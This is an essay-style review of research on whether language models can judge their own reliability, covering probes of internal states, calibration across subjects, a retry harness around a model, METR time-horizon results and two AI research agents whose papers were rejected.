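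A model that never expresses doubt may still have internal signals of it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is consistent with this, since the model's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely before its training as an assistant and much less closely afterwards. Stated confidence is therefore a poor basis for judging how simple monitoring could be. Probes avoid some of this problem because they read the model's internal activations before it produces its answer.

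### From one subject to another

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia questions, then tested it on questions about birth years, cities and Olympic medals. They compared it with the models' stated confidence and with predictors that used only the text of the question. On trivia, one of these text-only predictors was slightly better than the probe. The probe beat the best alternative in AUROC by 0.10 to 0.22 for birth years, 0.05 to 0.18 for cities and 0.04 to 0.15 for medals. The text-only predictors had apparently learned to recognize hard trivia questions, which helped little on the other subjects.

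The same probe was close to useless on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems such as working out how many clips someone sold over two months. Training it on more questions did not help. The probe did well on bare sums like 5 plus 2, so it does not fail on numbers in general. The likely reason is that it reads the model's state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. That state may already reflect whether the model has stored a fact such as someone's birth year, but in a word problem the model may not go wrong until the third step of its working.

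A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems can work on another. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe that helps a model abandon unpromising attempts at a problem. After training on GSM8K, it did almost as well on Olympiad problems as a probe trained on them, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a broader test on 25 reasoning tasks, including logical, spatial, causal and arithmetic ones. The researchers recorded the internal states of two small models while the models reasoned in writing, and trained a probe on each task to distinguish reasoning that reached the right answer from reasoning that failed. When they tried each probe on every other task, it beat chance in 587 of 600 pairings, so success on very different tasks must have something in common.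 But the average AUROC between different types of task was only 0.65 for one model and 0.62 for the other, which means that, given one success and one failure, a probe ranked the failure higher more than a third of the time. Transfer to and from arithmetic was even weaker.

A probe can also do worse than chance on a dataset it wasn't trained on. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, where each answer comes with a question and a passage of text. Across eight models, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47. At 0.18, the probe gives the wrong answer a higher score than the right one 82% of the time. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the models did contain the information, but in a direction almost at right angles to the first probe's. The paper recommends training on several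 datasets together, so that the probe is less likely to rely on directions that work for only one.

A monitor that reverses on a new subject gives no sign of having done so, since its scores look like any others. To find out, someone has to mark a sample of answers from that subject, and conformal error margins would need a fresh sample for the same reason. This needn't take long. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a monitor on eight models' answers to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and moved it to trivia:

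| Monitor, tested on trivia | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on trivia | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on exam questions | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| Trained on exam questions, then recalibrated on 5% of the trivia | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The monitor lost calibration but kept all its resolution, much as Kadavath's models had, and several hundred graded answers restored most of its calibration. The monitor is itself a language model with eight billion parameters, and it stores a good deal of trivia. If it were small, this result would be the best evidence against premise 3.

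Models' own confidence transfers poorly as well. In one part of *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), eleven models attempted tasks that depended on a skill without naming it, as a history question might depend on arithmetic. A model whose self-knowledge carried over would show less confidence on tasks that relied on its weak subjects. The correlations between skill and confidence were weak, between 0.02 and 0.18 in absolute value.

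Models also failed to combine their confidence in separate subjects. If a model gets 80% of geography questions and 70% of arithmetic questions right, and its errors are unrelated, its confidence on a task that needs both should be about 56%. On 112 tasks that each combined two subjects, all 16 models had an average confidence above 73% but got fewer than 54% right. Some figures in Wang's single-author preprint don't agree with one another, so the exact values are uncertain. Much of the excess confidence may come from the general overconfidence that Kalai's argument predicts. But even with perfect monitors for geography and arithmetic, the routing problem would remain, and something would also have to work out whether errors in the two subjects tend to coincide.

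### Does a model have inside information?

Carruthers thinks people judge their own minds much as they judge other people's. The corresponding question about language models is whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model does with the same information. If it doesn't, a monitor outside the model could be just as accurate as one built into it.

Xiao and colleagues trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from exam questions alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models were also given the answers, Qwen was better at judging whether both models' answers were correct, presumably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

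In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that agreement between models obscures the result of this kind of comparison. Models of similar size get mostly the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A monitor can therefore predict one model's success well by reading another model's states.

To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained one probe on the internal states of the model whose answers it had to predict, and another on a different model's states for the same question. On factual questions, the probe trained on the model's own states now did better. The advantage was small, averaging between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC across layers for four models on two of the factual datasets. It was absent in the early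 layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving a fact. In mathematics there was no advantage, and on one dataset the other model's states were often more informative.

This makes sense if the facts people remember vary more from person to person than the problems they find hard. Students memorise different dates, for example, but a long, tricky calculation is hard for all of them.

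Two studies of models' behaviour in general, not only their errors, give conflicting evidence on whether models have private information about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in new tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did, while another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when predicting their behaviour from the same records. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict what it will do next. A model's own explanations helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Perhaps explanations carry some private information that models fail to use when they forecast their own behaviour directly.

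At least about its own errors, a language model seems to know little that an outside monitor can't detect, which helps anyone who wants to build a separate monitor. But the outside monitors in these experiments were either large models or probes reading a large model's states, so they weren't narrow. Nearly all the work on internal states also uses small or medium-sized open models, because outsiders can't examine the states of the strongest ones.

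### What a working probe reads

Suppose the parent pastes the thermometer's recall notice into a chatbot, then later types in her son's temperature and asks whether he has a fever. A probe reads the vector at the end of her question. If the notice lowers the probe's score, the model must already have connected the factory's announcement with the temperature reading, because the probe's 8,192 numbers contain nothing about factories. A small probe may therefore detect an unreliable answer without containing the knowledge needed to judge it, as long as the model has that knowledge.

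A probe's success may therefore mean either that monitoring is simple or that the large model has already done the difficult part and encoded the result in a form that a simple probe can read.

Some evidence suggests that the signal is simple. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found directions inside small models that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. By strengthening these signals, they could make a model refuse questions about people it had information on, or invent facts about people it had none on. Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns and could still predict much of the models' success on factual questions. This familiarity resembles the "feeling of knowing" that people use as a cue, and it explains why a probe trained on trivia works for birth years. Like other such cues, it would not help with the recalled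 thermometer.

Other findings suggest that the model does most of the computation needed to judge reliability. The same probe performs poorly on the early layers and improves until about the middle of the model. The words of the question are available from the start, so the information the probe uses takes many layers to compute. Recognising a name might also take several layers, so this doesn't rule out that the probe detects familiarity. The probe's failure on word problems fits too, because there was nothing for it to detect before the model had done the reasoning. And when Kadavath's models received a relevant document, their estimates rose, so information on any subject could in principle affect the signal once it was in the prompt.

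Comparing a probe with a text-only predictor isn't a clean test, because the predictor can draw on broad knowledge of its own. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used another large neural network, which OpenAI had trained on a great deal of text, to turn the questions into numbers for their text-only predictors. The large monitor in Xiao's study has the same problem. Seeing which answer a model had chosen improved the monitor's accuracy by 7 percentage points, because the monitor could use its own knowledge to judge whether the answer was right. It is a module in the loose sense that it has a single job, but it relies on broad training.

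A more informative test would add one damaging sentence to a prompt, and a harmless sentence of the same length to another copy, and compare the probe's scores. The damaging sentence could be about any subject, such as the brother's confession about the mug of tea. A probe that measures familiarity would score the two prompts alike. If the score fell only for the damaging sentence, across many unrelated subjects, the model must have identified the sentence as relevant.

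Defenders of the argument could accept that result without giving up any premise, because the assessment would have used whatever the model knew, as premise 3 allows, and the narrow probe would only have displayed it. The result would give more support to people who deny premise 2. If a general reasoner produces a readable estimate of its own reliability while answering, self-assessment doesn't have to be built separately, though the system may not act on the estimate. Current probes transfer unevenly, which suggests that any such estimate is incomplete, or scattered over several directions that a single probe can't follow.

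Neither outcome would help someone build a general AI from narrow parts, because a probe can detect only what the underlying system has computed. No amount of training would let a probe attached to the fever detector pick up the recall.

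## Whether weak self-monitoring is what holds AI systems back

Even if the four-premise argument is sound, a system that misjudges some of its own beliefs could still get better at everything its users care about. People who call self-monitoring a bottleneck make the further claim that weak self-monitoring already limits what AI systems can do.

### What a bottleneck would look like

If weak self-monitoring is what holds AI systems back, better monitoring or control should raise a system's performance a good deal, even when its first-order ability stays the same. Gains in other abilities should also eventually stop helping if monitoring and control don't improve.

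The first prediction can be true when the second is false. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, the system gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. It will succeed on 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of tasks. Now add a monitor that catches four mistakes in five, and suppose the system fixes every mistake it catches. The rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 5% to 1% per step, and success rises to 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%. But a system with no monitor that made a fifth as many mistakes would do equally well. If e is the chance of a mistake at each of n steps and m is the share of mistakes that stay uncorrected, then

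P(success) = (1 − e × m)ⁿ

Only the product of e and m matters, so halving e always helps as much as halving m. Monitoring is valuable here, but it isn't a bottleneck, because more ordinary skill can make up for weak monitoring.

Other tasks fail for reasons that more skill at the individual steps can't fix. The parent can read the display correctly and follow the doctor's advice for a fever to the letter, and none of it helps if the thermometer is faulty. If 30% of tasks rest on a false assumption like that, and the system never questions it, then

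P(success) = 0.7 × (1 − e × m)ⁿ

which can't exceed 70% however small e becomes. The sign of a bottleneck is therefore a plateau. Performance should level off as the system becomes more skilled, then rise again when it gets better at questioning itself.

### The case that models lack the skill

The forum post that treats metacognitive skills as central to the gap between language models and people begins with the observation that the same model can seem brilliant on one problem and incompetent on the next. According to the post, people have learned many small habits for managing their thinking, such as pausing to review their progress or deciding how important a conclusion is before accepting it. These habits become automatic, so people seldom notice them or write about them. Models learn largely from text, which contains much less about how people keep their reasoning on track than about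 grammar and facts. This is a plausible reason why models would lack such skills, but it doesn't show that the lack causes their failures.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, reach a similar view from research on human wisdom. They think people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, for instance because nobody can list the possible outcomes or because the values involved have no common scale. People handle these problems with rules of thumb and stories about causes, and they need further skills to manage the rules. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your judgement" and "trust whoever knows more" are both sensible rules, and her wisdom lies in seeing which one applies. They argue that AI systems are particularly weak at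 this kind of management, and that this makes them less robust, explainable, cooperative and safe.

The cardiologist's choice fits premise 3, since it depends on what she knows about a colleague as well as about hearts. But the case for a bottleneck here rests on an analogy with people and doesn't include an experiment in which better metacognition improved an AI system. Johnson and colleagues also give a reason to doubt it. Much of human metacognition exists to save limited mental effort. A machine with far more computation might reasonably put in more effort instead, and if it can check everything, it has less need to judge what to check.

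The forum post takes its evidence mainly from an early version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), which directly compares people with models. The researchers recorded 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and collected 450 written chains of reasoning from 15 models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 then scored every transcript for 28 elements of reasoning, including checking a step, setting goals and assessing one's own limits. The post took the study to show that people think about their own thinking much more than models do, and that models narrow their strategies when problems become vague.

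In the revised version of the study, after an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' reasoning than in people's, including checking individual steps and judging overall progress. Both groups used fewer elements on loosely defined problems, with a drop of 41% in people and 26% in models.

People and the models differed in when they monitored themselves. On loosely defined problems, people checked their work about as much as on well-defined ones and paid slightly more attention to their goals and limits. The models did less of all of these on the loosely defined problems. Li and colleagues suggest that models check themselves where an answer can be recomputed because their training rewarded that. This pattern is better evidence for the post's view than a general lack of self-monitoring would have been, since a reasoner most needs to monitor itself when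 nothing else will reveal a mistake.

How often someone reflects is a poor guide to how much it helps. People who got an answer wrong had spent 25% of their reasoning on metacognition, compared with 17% for those who got it right. Much of the difference came from remarks like "I am not good at this type of problems." These people had noticed that they were struggling but still got the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues report that prompting models to reflect can improve their reasoning, but that reasoning models can also reinforce their own errors when the reflection is flawed.

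Li and colleagues then changed how models reasoned by identifying the order of steps associated with success on each type of problem and instructing the models to follow it. For a dilemma, the models were told to identify the competing positions, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and follow each one to its consequences. The five most accurate of 15 open models gained 5.3 percentage points overall and 18.8 on dilemmas. The five least accurate lost 3.6 points, perhaps because they struggled to follow a plan while solving a problem.

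For the more capable models, this fits the first prediction, because the models stayed the same and only the control of their reasoning changed. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because a dilemma has no answer key. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against a reference answer written by another model, and it may have favoured answers that were merely well organised. The top five also included models as small as the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, so the gain may not carry over to much stronger systems.

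### A controller that decides when to try again

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the first prediction more directly. They asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after answering each question. The models were right more often when their ratings were higher, but they didn't consistently reason for longer about the questions they doubted. The researchers therefore built a controller, which they call a metacognitive harness, around Claude Sonnet 4.6.

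1. Before starting on a problem, the model rates how likely it is to know how to solve it.
2. It solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier, trained on 100 other problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again.
4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons. It doesn't see its earlier working, which might lead it into the same mistake.
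5. If there have been several attempts, a final step compares their working and picks one answer, without seeing the ratings.

They compared the harness with other ways of spending extra computation on the same model, using 1,859 questions about science, programming and images:

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer once | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
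| Criticise the answer and revise it | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Make the model keep reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Have a separate scoring model pick from several answers | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Have a language model read all the attempts and answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness beat the next best method by 3.2 points at just over half the cost. The gains came on questions where the model gave its first answer a low rating. Accuracy on those rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy on questions with a high rating fell from 67% to 64%.

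It is less clear how much of this came from self-monitoring. The harness also gives the model more attempts and a way to choose among them, and either could help without any self-assessment. On a sample of 100 questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the classifier with random decisions to retry, keeping the average number of attempts the same. The sample was harder to improve on than the full set. The model scored 44.0% when it answered once, 45.7% with random retries and 47.0% with the full harness. With so few questions, the 1.3-point difference between random retries and the full harness could easily be chance. The ratings were informative, since 77% of the answers that the harness accepted at the first attempt were right, compared with 43% under random decisions. They may have been useful largely for avoiding wasted attempts.

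The experiment also gives a rough limit on how much better monitoring could help in this setting. The harness produced at least one right answer on 62.2% of all questions, so a perfect judge of those attempts would have raised its score by only about five points. On the other 38%, none of the model's attempts was right, so a judge would have had no right answer to pick. More attempts or better feedback might have produced right answers to some of these questions, but a good part of the shortfall looks like a lack of first-order ability.

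These results may not hold for other models. Cao and colleagues tested the harness only on Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine models they examined that met all their standards for both resolution and calibration. Gemini 3 Flash had better resolution (an AUROC of 0.83 for the two ratings combined, against 0.76 for Sonnet), but its stated confidence was far from its accuracy. The classifier corrected most of this mismatch, so Gemini might have benefited from the harness too.

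### Is the weak point monitoring or control?

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of what an agent has to judge: what it doesn't know, when to verify something, how much effort the task will take, and when the task is finished. For each claim about metacognition in models, the text examines what exactly the model monitors and whether the result changes what the model does. A model may monitor its confidence well enough to produce a good score but still not act on it.

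Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, think the second is the remaining problem. Models may have signals about their own reliability and still not use them to choose actions, which is the case of monitoring without control that Nelson and Narens described. They propose scoring agents on five criteria over the whole course of a task. Four of these measure how well an agent uses parts that it usually has already:

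- whether it changes its approach when the context calls for it (its control flow);
- whether it keeps track of facts and notices contradictions over a long task (its memory);
- whether it combines information from different sources (its tools);
- whether it changes its strategy after a failure (its planning).

The fifth is metacognitive monitoring, which they say current designs usually have no component for. A tester might measure it by giving the agent an unsolvable task and checking whether it says, without prompting, that the task is unsolvable, or by varying the difficulty and checking whether the agent adjusts its effort to match.

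Such a test could help identify what limits an agent, because two agents with the same success rate might fail for different reasons. But Upreti and colleagues leave the benchmark to future work, so nobody can yet say how existing agents would score. Their fifth criterion also combines calibration and failure detection with how an agent uses effort and chooses a strategy. An agent could therefore score low because it failed to notice a problem or because it noticed and carried on. Anyone using the test to decide what to fix would need to report how well the agent notices problems separately from how well it responds to them.

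The results from the harness suggest that both monitoring and control are weak. Sonnet's ratings helped identify which questions were hard for it, but without a controller the model made little use of them, which is a failure of control. The ratings also did not help in choosing among several answers to the same hard question. Those answers all received nearly the same rating, and ratings varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem. In a test on the 100-question sample, always choosing the attempt with the highest rating scored 44%, no better than answering once.

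If control were the only weak point, a narrow component might fix it. The classifier in the harness contains no knowledge of science or programming and uses two numbers to decide whether to try again. But those numbers, like a probe's inputs, come from a large model that has read the problem, so the design doesn't show that monitoring itself can be narrow.

### Progress without a dedicated monitor

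The second prediction says that gains in other abilities should stall. Until now, on the best-known measures, they haven't.

The research organisation METR estimates the length of task an AI model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the longest time METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

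In the simple model of a task with many steps, the chance of success falls to one half when n is about 0.69/(e × m). A horizon about sixty times as long therefore means that uncorrected mistakes became about sixty times rarer. The AI models may have made fewer mistakes or corrected more of them, and the horizon alone isn't enough to tell which.

A measure based on a 50% success rate could also miss a plateau at 70%. METR calculates a second horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that this horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. If unquestioned assumptions ruined 30% of tasks at every length, models would not succeed 80% of the time at any length. Any such ceiling on METR's tasks must therefore be above 80%.

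Defenders of the bottleneck claim can reply that self-monitoring improved along with everything else. Reasoning models learn in training to check their steps and backtrack, so their monitoring could have improved without a separate monitor. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that only an added component could help, but it makes the bottleneck claim impossible to test unless someone measures monitoring independently of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, mention one such measurement from their own work on standard tests, in which leading models remained poor at telling which tasks they had completed successfully even as their accuracy rose. If that is right, ability has grown a good deal without good monitoring, at least on the kinds of task in those tests.

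ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of small interactive games by playing them. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, which is meant to treat all companies' models alike. To do well, a player has to abandon wrong guesses about the rules, so the test should be hard for a system that never questions itself. The rise could come from better self-monitoring inside the model or from better guesses, and the score doesn't separate the two.

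On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. This jump comes closer to what the first prediction describes, because adding a component to an unchanged model made a very large difference. But the component managed the information available to the model as it played and didn't estimate how reliable the model's conclusions were, so the comparison is no evidence about self-monitoring. If anything, it suggests that handling a long history was the bigger constraint on Astra in these games.

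METR's tasks and ARC's games can both be scored automatically, which favours the sceptics. Li and colleagues found that models check themselves most where an answer can be recomputed. Poor self-monitoring would be more likely to cause a plateau on work where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right.

### Agents that did the engineering

Research is work of that sort, and the evidence from it is mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's report *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

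An intervention could mean that the agent was confident and wrong, that it needed permission to use a machine, that the instructions were unclear, or that someone had a better idea. The figure doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't show that misjudged confidence was the problem. Even if weak monitoring doesn't limit what the agent can do, it matters to an employer, because someone who doesn't know which half of the tasks will need her has to watch all of them. Cacioli similarly argues that a question-answering model that gets fewer answers right but reliably flags its errors is often more useful.

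Kirgis and colleagues report a failure in enough detail to look for its causes. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. One question was about the characters, or "personas", that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

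At first sight, the agents seem to have known that their papers were bad. Each could send its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished document and a reviewer's form. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no good detector could exist. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the reviewing agent also wrote that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish it.

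The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a different approach, although both could have. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then never revised its solution in the more than four days that remained. Both runs ended with over half the budget for model use unspent. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its reviewer rejected the paper again. This looks like the gap between monitoring and control, on a much larger scale than in the harness experiment.

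Weak monitoring was also at fault. The reviews mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts thought far worse, and Kirgis and colleagues think a better calibrated review might have persuaded the agents to change course. The reviews also listed fatal objections among many minor ones, without making clear which mattered most. Before any review, both agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, so they must have trusted those tests too much. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record, and nobody knows whether this one could have recognised a good paper.

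Other failures had little to do with self-assessment. The agents exceeded page limits that they had acknowledged at the start, apparently because they lost track of instructions over a long run. Kirgis and colleagues also think the agents lacked creativity once their first ideas had failed, though some of their co-authors blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to get locked into one view. The task may also have encouraged the agents to carry on, since it required a paper and gave them no option to report failure. The study can't show how much each cause contributed, because it covered only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

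Another run gives some idea of what better control alone would achieve. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran it in a loop. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, a second copy of the model reviewed the draft, and the loop sent the agent back to work with the review. This agent did find real data of the kind it needed. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The loop could keep the agent working after a bad review, but it couldn't supply a better idea to work on. The draft again contained no new contribution, and the reviewers again rejected it.
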